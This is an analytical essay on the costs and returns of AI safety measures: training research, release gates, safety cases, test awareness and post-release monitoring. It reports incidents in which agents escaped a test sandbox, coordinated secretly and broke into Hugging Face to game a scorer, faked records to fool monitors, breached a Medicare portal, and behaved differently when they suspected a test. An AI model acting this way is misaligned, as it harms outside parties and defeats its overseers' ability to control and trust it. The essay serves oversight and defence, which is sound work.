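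Even a real drop in the rate of violations may not reduce the total number. The rate fell by a factor of about 13, so if agents encountered about 13 times as many tempting situations, there would be as many violations as before.

### One project, several models

The strongest argument for upstream work is that its results can last. If a training method lowers expected loss by V on one model and works equally well on k successive models, it is worth kV. If only a share ρ of the effect survives each new model, it is worth

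V · (1 − ρᵏ) / (1 − ρ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project costs $10 million once and saves $6 million on the first model, so it loses money on that model alone. A monitoring team costs $4 million and saves $10 million on each model, so it always returns $2.50 per dollar.

| What happens to the research | Loss avoided | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| It protects one model | $6m | $0.60 |
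| It protects five models equally well | $30m | $3.00 |
| It protects five models, losing 30% of its effect each time | $16.6m | $1.66 |
| It has a 50% chance of failing, and otherwise protects five models | $15m | $1.50 |
| It protects five models, and an equally large developer copies it | $60m | $6.00 |

Whether the research is a better use of effort than monitoring therefore depends on how likely it is to work, how long its results stay useful, and who else uses them. The comparison should also count anything lasting that the monitoring team produces, such as software that will work for the next model.

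Counting models can also overstate a method's benefit. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. If each model mostly replaced the last, a method that worked on all three may have protected users for only half a year or so. Multiplying the benefit by k works only if each model is used as much and for as long as the first. Otherwise, counting months of use is better than counting models.

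Developers can sometimes copy safety research at little cost. Tice and colleagues saved one pretraining run by taking the ordinary version of their model from the *Deep Ignorance* project, and they published their own models, documents and test questions. But the developer that pays for research doesn't receive what its competitors save by copying it. Suppose the research loses 30% of its effect with each new model. The developer would earn $1.66 per dollar spent on it, so it should choose monitoring, which returns $2.50. If an equally large competitor copies the method for free, the return to society is $3.33. A government or charity should therefore place a higher value than a developer would on research that others can use.

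Safety work during development can also remain effective after a model's weights are public and the developer can no longer recall them. Protection that resists retraining, such as the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, still works in every copy.

### Why the return may be lower than it looks

It is hard to know whether safety work during development has succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Even with full access to its own models, the company had been more confident about them than it later thought justified. If the monitoring team can also find such incidents, its work helps developers estimate more accurately how much safety work during development achieves.

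Some research fails. Tice and colleagues also tested whether good examples would prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of unsafe material starts to misbehave more widely. They found that the examples did not prevent it. Negative results can save other researchers from repeating the work, but they don't make the next model safer.

A method that works on a small model may not work on a stronger one. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models that Tice and colleagues trained, which were too weak to carry out a long deception even if they tended to deceive. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size, which is some reason for optimism. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

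A sudden failure is worse than a gradual one. If each new model has a 30% chance of making the method permanently useless, its expected value over five models is still $16.6 million, the same as when it loses 30% of its effect each time. But the developer may keep relying on a method that no longer works, and cut its monitoring because the models seem safe. Part of the research budget should therefore pay for retesting old methods on each new model.

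Safety research can also make AI more capable or more widely used. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone. Better training could also lead to wider use. If it halves the harm from each use and the developer responds by doubling the number of uses, users benefit but the expected loss stays the same. The training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro cut false claims on Moonshot's own stress test from 23.4% to 8.3%. The same upgrade raised hacking ability from 33.3% to 81%, so anyone who counts the greater accuracy as a safety gain should weigh the extra hacking ability against it.

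## What does a release gate buy?

Training can make dangerous models rarer, but some will still reach the end of development, and somebody has to decide whether to release them. A release gate can err by passing a dangerous model or by blocking a safe one.

Suppose 1,000 models come up for release and 5% of them are dangerous. The gate catches 80% of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

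| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe models | 95 | 855 | 950 |

About 1.2% of the models that pass are dangerous (10 of 865), compared with 5% if there were no gate. If the gate caught only 40% of the dangerous models, 30 of them would pass and the figure would be 3.4%. In general, if a share p of models is dangerous, and the gate catches a share c of these and has a false-alarm rate of f, the dangerous share of the models that pass is

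p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Most of the blocked models (95 of 135) are safe, even though the gate is fairly accurate, because dangerous models are rare. A developer may therefore stop trusting a gate that is working well.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of block has happened. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of a model over concerns about whether it stayed within what users had authorised and how it reported back to them. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. In the same piece, Fazl Barez of Oxford University warned that training a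 model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. If a developer keeps adjusting a dangerous model without fixing that problem, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the first three will pass.

### When does a stricter gate cost more than it saves?

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does $500 million of harm on average, that blocking any model costs $40 million in delay and extra work, and that the developer uses the delay to repair the dangerous models. The table uses invented numbers to compare four gates, with all costs averaged over every model that comes up for release.

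| Gate | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $25.0m | $0 | $25.0m |
| Lenient | 60% | 3% | $10.0m | $2.3m | $12.3m |
| Standard | 80% | 10% | $5.0m | $5.4m | $10.4m |
| Strict | 90% | 30% | $2.5m | $13.2m | $15.7m |

The standard gate has the lowest total cost. The strict gate would prevent another $2.5 million of harm per model but add $7.8 million in delay costs. It would be worthwhile if a dangerous release did more than about $1.6 billion of harm, which is more plausible for a model with public weights because they can't be recalled. It would also be worthwhile if more than about 15% of models were dangerous, so better safety work during development weakens the case for it.

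The strict gate would also be worth its cost if each delay cost less than about $13 million. A developer may therefore gain more by quickly rechecking blocked models, which shortens the delays caused by false alarms, than by making the tests stricter or looser.

The best gate for the developer may not be the best for society. If the developer bears the whole cost of delay but only a fifth of the harm, the standard gate costs it $6.4 million per model and the lenient one $4.3 million, so it would choose the lenient gate even though the standard one is better for society as a whole. This is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the release but argued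 that such choices need independent oversight.

Release conditions cause false alarms too. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's filters because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests. They still blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's filters had at launch.

### Testing the model and its safeguards separately

Developers usually start with capability tests, which measure whether a model could help with something dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, concluded from its tests of Mythos 5.1 that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to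 develop a new one.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards. The earlier tests show what an attacker could do by getting around the safeguards or stealing the model, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work. The paper illustrates this with four models, all now old, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly.

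A developer that tested only knowledge would have rated GPT-4o and o1 as equally risky, and one that tested only compliance would have rated o1 and Gemini as equally safe. If somebody stole both o1 and Gemini, o1 would probably be more dangerous. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless chemistry questions as a substitute, and they chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily. The example therefore supports running both tests but is little help in deciding where to set the thresholds.

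Good test results with safeguards in place may also depend on how hard the testers tried. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the time its experts needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. If testers had been given only one hour, a release gate could have passed the newer models as secure.

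Even after thorough tests, someone still has to decide whether to release the model. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the higher biology threshold, but complained that nobody had said what result would have crossed it. Graders estimated that the work experts did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken them 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. If the developer doesn't commit to a number beforehand, it can loosen the gate a little for each new model without anyone noticing, including its own staff.

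### Arguing that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The method began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to other dangerous industries. For an AI model, a case might combine test results with evidence about the model's training and the monitoring planned after release.

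*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases that begin only when a finished model is ready for deployment. Such a case mostly argues that the model is safe because the developer's tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aerospace engineers rely on tests too, but the main reason to trust an aircraft is how they designed and built it. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to start with development and continue until the developer retires the model. It should cover, for instance, any changes to training that limit the model's knowledge of weapons, and the decision to build a model whose reasoning is harder to read.

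If careful development lowers the share of dangerous models from 5% to 1%, the formula for the gate implies that only 0.2% of the models that pass the standard gate are dangerous. With a gate that catches only 40% of dangerous models, the figure is 0.7%, which is still lower than the 1.2% that the standard gate achieves with ordinary development. Evidence about how a developer built a model can therefore be worth more than better tests before release, if that evidence is sound.

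A safety case can also become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made. They cite the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. That seems right in principle, but a team whose launch depends on the safety case still has a strong incentive to leave out evidence against it.

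OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, moves partway towards an earlier start. It proposes that developers must produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. Feakins and colleagues would probably want more, since they also object to writing separate cases for separate stages when a decision at one stage affects the others.

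Outside evaluators can challenge the developer's argument. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are assessing the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The arrangement includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These rules matter because an evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

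### Releasing a model in stages

At a release gate, a developer can approve a model for some users and withhold it from others. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it had vetted, while everyone else could use the more restricted Fable 5.1. False alarms then do less harm, because a vetted security researcher can still use Mythos for work that Fable's filters would block.

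A developer can also loosen the limits over time. Suppose an AI issues acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

This arrangement starts as a gate on each prescription and gradually turns into monitoring. During the first 100 cases, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. Afterwards, the physician can only correct a mistake that has already reached the patient. This is a reasonable risk if the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, because a later review couldn't undo the harm.

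The early checks are likely to reveal common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a harmful mistake with one patient in 20, the first 100 cases would almost certainly include at least one. If the rate were one patient in 1,000, the chance would be about 10% in the first 100 cases and 39% in the first 500. Finding rare mistakes is therefore left mostly to the weekly sample. If physicians checked 50 prescriptions a week and recognised every mistake, they would take 20 weeks on average to find the first mistake at the one-in-1,000 rate.

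### Do models behave in use as they do in tests?

How many problems a release gate catches depends on whether a model behaves the same way in tests as it does with real users. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

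The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. A model might suspect a test almost as often during ordinary work, in which case its suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart. To judge how far to trust a test, evaluators need to know whether the model suspects it is being tested more often during tests than during real use, and how its behavior changes when it does.

Some evidence suggests that suspecting a test affects what models do. cheema reports that in Anthropic's own audits, awareness of a test influenced one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic's investigators used tools that examine a model's internal workings, so they could count suspicions that the model never wrote down. But these percentages don't show whether the affected choices made the model look safer or less safe.

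A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the British cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulations of the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other developers' models.

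They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think that everything is simulated. Otherwise an evaluator might excuse the behavior as play-acting and pass a model that behaves the same way in the real world. Good behavior is weak evidence of safety when the model has recognised the test.

Models may also cheat on evaluations, which can inflate their measured ability. UK AISI searched its evaluations for cheating and treats the rate it found as a lower bound, because its monitor may have missed some cases. In one badly configured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. Evaluators can still learn something about how a model behaves from its attempts to cheat.

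### Why another test of the same kind may add little

If no model recognises tests, a second test that is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated mistakes would catch 80% of the dangerous models that got through the first. But if half of the dangerous models behave well whenever they are tested, no number of such tests can catch that half.

| Number of tests | Dangerous models caught if none recognise tests | Caught if half always behave well in tests |
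|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 40% |
| Two | 96% | 48% |
| Three | 99.2% | 49.6% |

If failing either test blocks a model, adding the second test also raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 19%. With the costs used earlier, if no model recognises tests, the second test prevents $4 million of harm per model and adds about $3.7 million in delay costs, so it is barely worth adding. If half of the dangerous models recognise tests and adapt, it prevents only $2 million of harm and adds about $3.6 million in delay costs, so the money would be better spent on another kind of evidence.

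*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* describes an extreme version of this problem, in which a capable AI has harmful goals and plans ahead. Even without proof that it was in the real world, the AI could estimate how much its situation would have cost to fake, and behave well unless the answer was more than any evaluator would pay. Faking a single question costs almost nothing, but faking a developer's entire internal network, with years of consistent research data and colleagues who reply to messages, would be extremely expensive. The AI would therefore behave well in every test an evaluator could afford, and could still act on its harmful goals where the stakes were highest.

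The essay concludes that testing before release alone gives no assurance about an AI of this kind. That follows if the AI can judge the cost of a fake correctly. The argument doesn't show that today's models have such plans, and Mythos 5's mistakes about real people suggest that it was bad at telling a simulation from the real world. But it is a good reason not to rely on tests alone as models become more capable.

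More realistic tests can be harder for models to detect. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. But a single mistake can be enough to give the test away. Realism can also be dangerous. Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in the British institute's cybersecurity tests when Mythos 5 attacked real people, and that it no longer is. If deployed models still have internet access, removing it from tests makes the tests safer but also gives a model an easy way to recognise real use.

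A developer could restrict the model's information in both tests and real use, so that the two look the same. According to the essay, this is worth trying but probably wouldn't work for the most important tasks, since an AI can't run a company without knowing about it. The essay describes adding deliberate errors to real use as less promising, because developers can copy only the flaws they have thought of, and errors in important information would spoil the work.

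Evidence from outside formal tests looks more promising. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, as Anthropic's investigators did, or observe it doing real work. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI watches its models during training and internal use, and uses AI auditors to look for misbehavior. These methods may also miss dangerous models, but they are more likely than formal tests to catch some of those that behave well when tested.

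### Where should the gate stand?

To observe a model at work internally, a company has to let staff use it before deciding whether to release it publicly. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that some of the worst risks arise before that decision, so a gate at public release comes too late for them. Thieves could steal the model as soon as it exists. Employees could misuse it in secret. An AI agent with goals of its own could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers while the company is still training it or using it internally. METR contrasts AI models with cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, so testing them before sale makes sense.

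Suppose that 30% of the harm from a dangerous model would come from use inside the company. A gate at public release that catches 80% of dangerous models can prevent at most 56% of the total harm. An equally accurate gate before staff use the model could prevent 80%. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and forecasting them before training, while keeping tests before public release.

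An incident in July 2026 supports METR's argument. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A gate at public release would therefore not have applied to it.

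Developers had already begun to move some requirements earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, regardless of release plans. OpenAI first applied that label in September 2026, to Astra. Anthropic now reviews models before internal deployment, according to its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic argues in the same report that, for the kinds of misalignment it knows about or expects to appear only in certain contexts, external use is less likely than internal use to lead to catastrophic harm.

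OpenAI described a more complete system in November 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The move to staff use is a large step because the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can follow its actions. It also replays records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave, which may be harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented scenario.

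OpenAI then uses what it learns from staff use to help decide whether to release the model publicly. Outside organisations also test the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews the alarms raised during internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed.

An early gate makes staff wait for a useful tool, and the developer may have to repeat the tests after further training changes the model. A very strict gate before staff use would also keep the developer from collecting some of the best evidence for the later gate. A sensible compromise is to let a few employees use the model under close supervision first, much as the physicians in the acne example check every prescription for the first 100 patients.

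A release gate, however early, can't prevent the theft of a model that already exists. METR points out that a developer can end the risks of public or internal use by stopping that use, but stopping training doesn't remove the risk that somebody steals the weights. Only good security, or not training the model at all, protects against that, so a developer worried mainly about theft should fund security before more tests.

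## What do monitoring and response buy after release?

Some dangerous models will be approved for release, and others will do harm inside the company before the release decision. Monitoring and response can shorten the time in which harm grows, but they can't undo harm that has already happened. That time has four parts: detecting the failure, reporting it to the people who can deal with it, deciding what to do, and stopping the model.

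How much it helps to contain a failure sooner depends on how the harm grows. The table compares three invented failures that a developer contains either four or twelve weeks after they begin.

| How the harm grows | Total after 4 weeks | Total after 12 weeks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total doubles every week, starting from $10,000 | $160,000 | $41m | 256 |
| $10,000 of new harm each week | $40,000 | $120,000 | 3 |
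| $5m on the first day and none later | $5m | $5m | 1 |

Detecting the failure in week 4 instead of week 12 therefore cuts the harm 256-fold, threefold or not at all, assuming that the response is immediate. Many failures combine these patterns. Suppose an agent leaks customer records, causing a fixed loss of $5 million, and criminals then use the records for a fraud that grows as in the first row. The total harm is about $5.2 million after four weeks and $46 million after twelve, so earlier detection cuts it about ninefold rather than 256-fold. The doubling also has a limit, because a fraud eventually runs out of new victims.

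When harm doubles weekly, saving a week in any of the four parts halves the total harm, but some parts take much longer than others and so leave more time to save. Suppose the twelve weeks consist of eight to detect the failure, two to report it, one and a half to decide and half a week to stop the model. Halving the detection time would cut the harm 16-fold. An instant off switch would save only half a week and cut the harm by 29%.

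### Why an alarm isn't enough

Suppose a monitoring team detects 90% of incidents, but the people it alerts act in time on only a third of those. The company then contains 30% of incidents. Detecting 95% would raise this to about 32%, while acting in time on two-thirds of detected incidents would raise it to 60%. This company should first pay for people with the authority to stop a model and a tool that lets them do it.

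Responders hesitate because many alarms are false. If a needless pause costs $50,000 and failing to pause during a real incident costs $20 million, pausing is cheaper whenever the alarm has more than about a 0.25% chance of being real. An engineer on call may want far stronger evidence, because colleagues will complain the same day about a needless pause. The company therefore needs to agree beforehand on when to pause.

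### Who can see what a model is doing?

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the obstacles to monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as NIST AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

One classification divides monitoring into six kinds. A company can check whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs consistently, how well it serves its users, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. A large monitoring budget may therefore go mostly to keeping the service running, which prevents little of the harm that safety work aims to reduce.

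No single organisation can monitor everything after release. A developer can watch the requests that reach its own service, but often doesn't know what its customers' products do with the answers. A business that uses the model knows its own product but can't inspect the model, and it may not know which AI tools its staff use on personal accounts.

Rao and colleagues sort the obstacles that affect every kind of monitoring into five groups:

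- **Methods.** Monitors lack agreed standards for what to measure and what to do about an anomaly. A measure that suits one use may not suit another, and a model may respond differently to the same request each time. Close monitoring can also invade users' privacy.
- **Visibility.** Companies share little about incidents, and privacy law or contracts may forbid them to share logs. There is no standard way to identify which agent did what.
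- **Pace.** Suppliers add features faster than their customers can arrange to monitor them, and human reviewers may not keep up with a growing system.
- **Incentives.** Competition discourages oversight, companies give low priority to informing the rest of the industry, and monitoring creates paperwork.
- **Resources.** Monitoring needs money, computing and qualified staff.

A bigger budget directly relieves only the last of these obstacles. Ten more analysts won't help if the evidence is in a customer's logs and the contract doesn't allow access to them, so extra money may do more good if spent on a better contract. The workshops and papers can't show which obstacle causes the most harm, because they collect expert opinions and don't measure the delays.

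### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows where such delays can arise. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service called Artifactory. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, and times are in UTC.

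| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training begin leaving one another notes in Artifactory |
| May 26 | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices such activity at around this time |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff on call trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
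| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents takes Artifactory down. OpenAI finds the intrusion and rebuilds the service |
| July 7–8 | Cybersecurity tests resume, and agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and take passwords, keys and source code |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 | A new alarm sounds at OpenAI at 12:03, and staff start stopping the test at 17:37 |
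| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

Detection was fast at first, but reporting and decision-making failed. The staff who investigated the June 27 alarm knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and let them continue. On July 5, 40 days after the agents first reached the internet, the leaders handling the Artifactory outage still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered.

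OpenAI was much slower to detect the attack on Hugging Face itself. More than eight days passed between the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers and the alarm on July 19. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems, so its monitoring had worked faster than OpenAI's.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the safety organisation Redwood Research, examines why the agents attacked. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program apparently made no such check, so the agents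 could have cheated without the attack.

METR had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, so its account of the agents' motives is fairly strong. But it didn't examine how OpenAI handled the alarms. The evidence for the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to invent facts that make it look bad.

### The Medicare portal

In June, another internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then got into the Medicare portal early on June 19, Australian time.

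| Stage of the response | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its records | June 19 to August 12 | 54 days at most |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | August 12 to September 10 | 29 days at least |
| The agency notices the email | September 10 to 11 | 1.5 days |
| The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | September 11 to 15 | 4 days |

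OpenAI accounts for 83 of these 88 days. The agency's security staff checked the inbox for outside warnings only once a day, but seeing the email immediately would have saved just a day and a half. The Australian prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister later said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

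The agent read public and non-public files, but OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. The loss from reading those files was complete within about an hour, so a faster warning could not have prevented it.

A faster warning would still have helped because other intruders could still have exploited the portal's weakness. If another intruder had a 1% chance of finding it each week (an invented figure), the chance over 88 days would be about 12%. If OpenAI had emailed the agency the day after the breach and the agency had responded as it did in September, the chance would have been about 1%.

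### What do these cases show about released models?

Both cases involved a developer's own agents, so they can't show how often released models attack anyone. The unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Monitoring customers' use of OpenAI's products would have revealed neither attack. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning internally, but mostly when employees used them for programming, and much less in research.

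The missing safeguards, the shared software service and the decision to let the test continue are therefore evidence about internal deployment. They support extending monitoring to training runs and tests.

In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results suggest that the released products are much safer than the models in the test. But they are preliminary, and they don't apply if someone steals a model and runs it without the safeguards.

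### Which stage could have stopped each attack most cheaply?

These answers are judgements, since nobody has published the costs of the alternatives. In the Hugging Face case, the easiest opportunity to intervene was probably in responding to the June 27 alarm. The security tool had worked, staff had found the cause, and stopping the run would have lost OpenAI little more than some test results.

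Stopping the test in June would have worked only if OpenAI had kept it off until somebody understood how the agents were getting out. In July, OpenAI removed passwords, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt Artifactory, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service started.

An earlier fix might have taken almost as little effort. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Setting these tasks aside would have removed much of the motive for the attack. It would also have made the test less useful for measuring the strongest models, because some of the tasks may be very hard but not impossible.

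In the Medicare portal case, the least burdensome point to intervene was probably before internal use, when OpenAI could have required the usual safeguards for any agent with access to outside websites. The agent finished so quickly that a response had little chance of helping unless a monitor could block an action before it happened. If the usual safeguards would have spoiled the research, limiting the websites the agent could reach might have been less burdensome.

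### How quickly can a developer stop its own models?

On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the agents five and a half hours after the alarm. In that time, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's systems and gained control of a machine outside their test environment.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for severe alarms. If its safety, security and research staff can't conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. This rule would have stopped the agents by 12:33 in the July 19 incident, more than two hours before they read the secrets. It also guards against repeating the mistake of June 27, when responders treated letting the test run as the default. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alarm.

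OpenAI was also developing tools to find and stop tests quickly across the company. These would shorten only the time between an alarm and the stops that follow. Even an instant response to the July 19 alarm would have cut the time between the first theft from Hugging Face and the first stops by less than 3%. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because that attack had ended days earlier.

Stopping one test is also much easier than withdrawing a whole family of models. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On July 29, it shut down another saved version that it had overlooked. OpenAI also delayed reinforcement learning for its frontier models, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).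 A developer may therefore be able to recall a model in principle but still lack a complete list of its copies.

### What if a model can evade its monitors?

Some models can hide part of what they do. In about 7% of the records it examined, METR found that agents had made some parts misleading. All the cases it saw were small. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors used. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring program rather than people.

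Evasion can greatly reduce the return on monitoring. Suppose a company expects ten ordinary incidents a year, costing $1 million each, and faces a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million disaster. Each has an expected cost of $10 million a year. A monitoring programme that costs $8 million a year and prevents 60% of both losses saves $12 million. If the models capable of causing the disaster can evade it, the programme saves only $6 million, less than it costs.

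The company couldn't tell the two cases apart from its records, because the team would stop the same number of ordinary incidents in both. To find out, it would have to test its monitors against models trying to evade them. It could also keep a second set of records that agents can't alter, which may be more useful than adding more of the same monitoring. Weak detection also strengthens the case for limiting what agents can do, for instance by removing internet access.

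### What can a developer learn from an incident?

Developers also learn from responding to incidents, which a count of harms avoided leaves out. After the break-in, OpenAI searched its old training records and found that its agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses during one training run. Training had sometimes rewarded this. For instance, one agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

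These findings can improve both development and release decisions. OpenAI is adding training material about unauthorized access, penalizing such behavior during training, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. For release decisions, it has created a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach during a review of old training and test runs, which was probably part of its search for similar behavior.

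Suppose an investigation costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding a training fault that would otherwise cause ten incidents at $1 million each. It would prevent $3 million of harm on average, even though it can't reduce the harm from the incident that prompted it. METR estimates that its own investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI provided free. Three researchers spent six days at the company and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and the agents were often unreliable.

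A slow response can also make the next model worse. The agents that built the second message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI did not act on what a team saw in May, so further training reinforced the behavior. When a failure happens during training, stopping it quickly therefore also helps prevent it in later models.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used this incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behavior, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, which did not happen in June.

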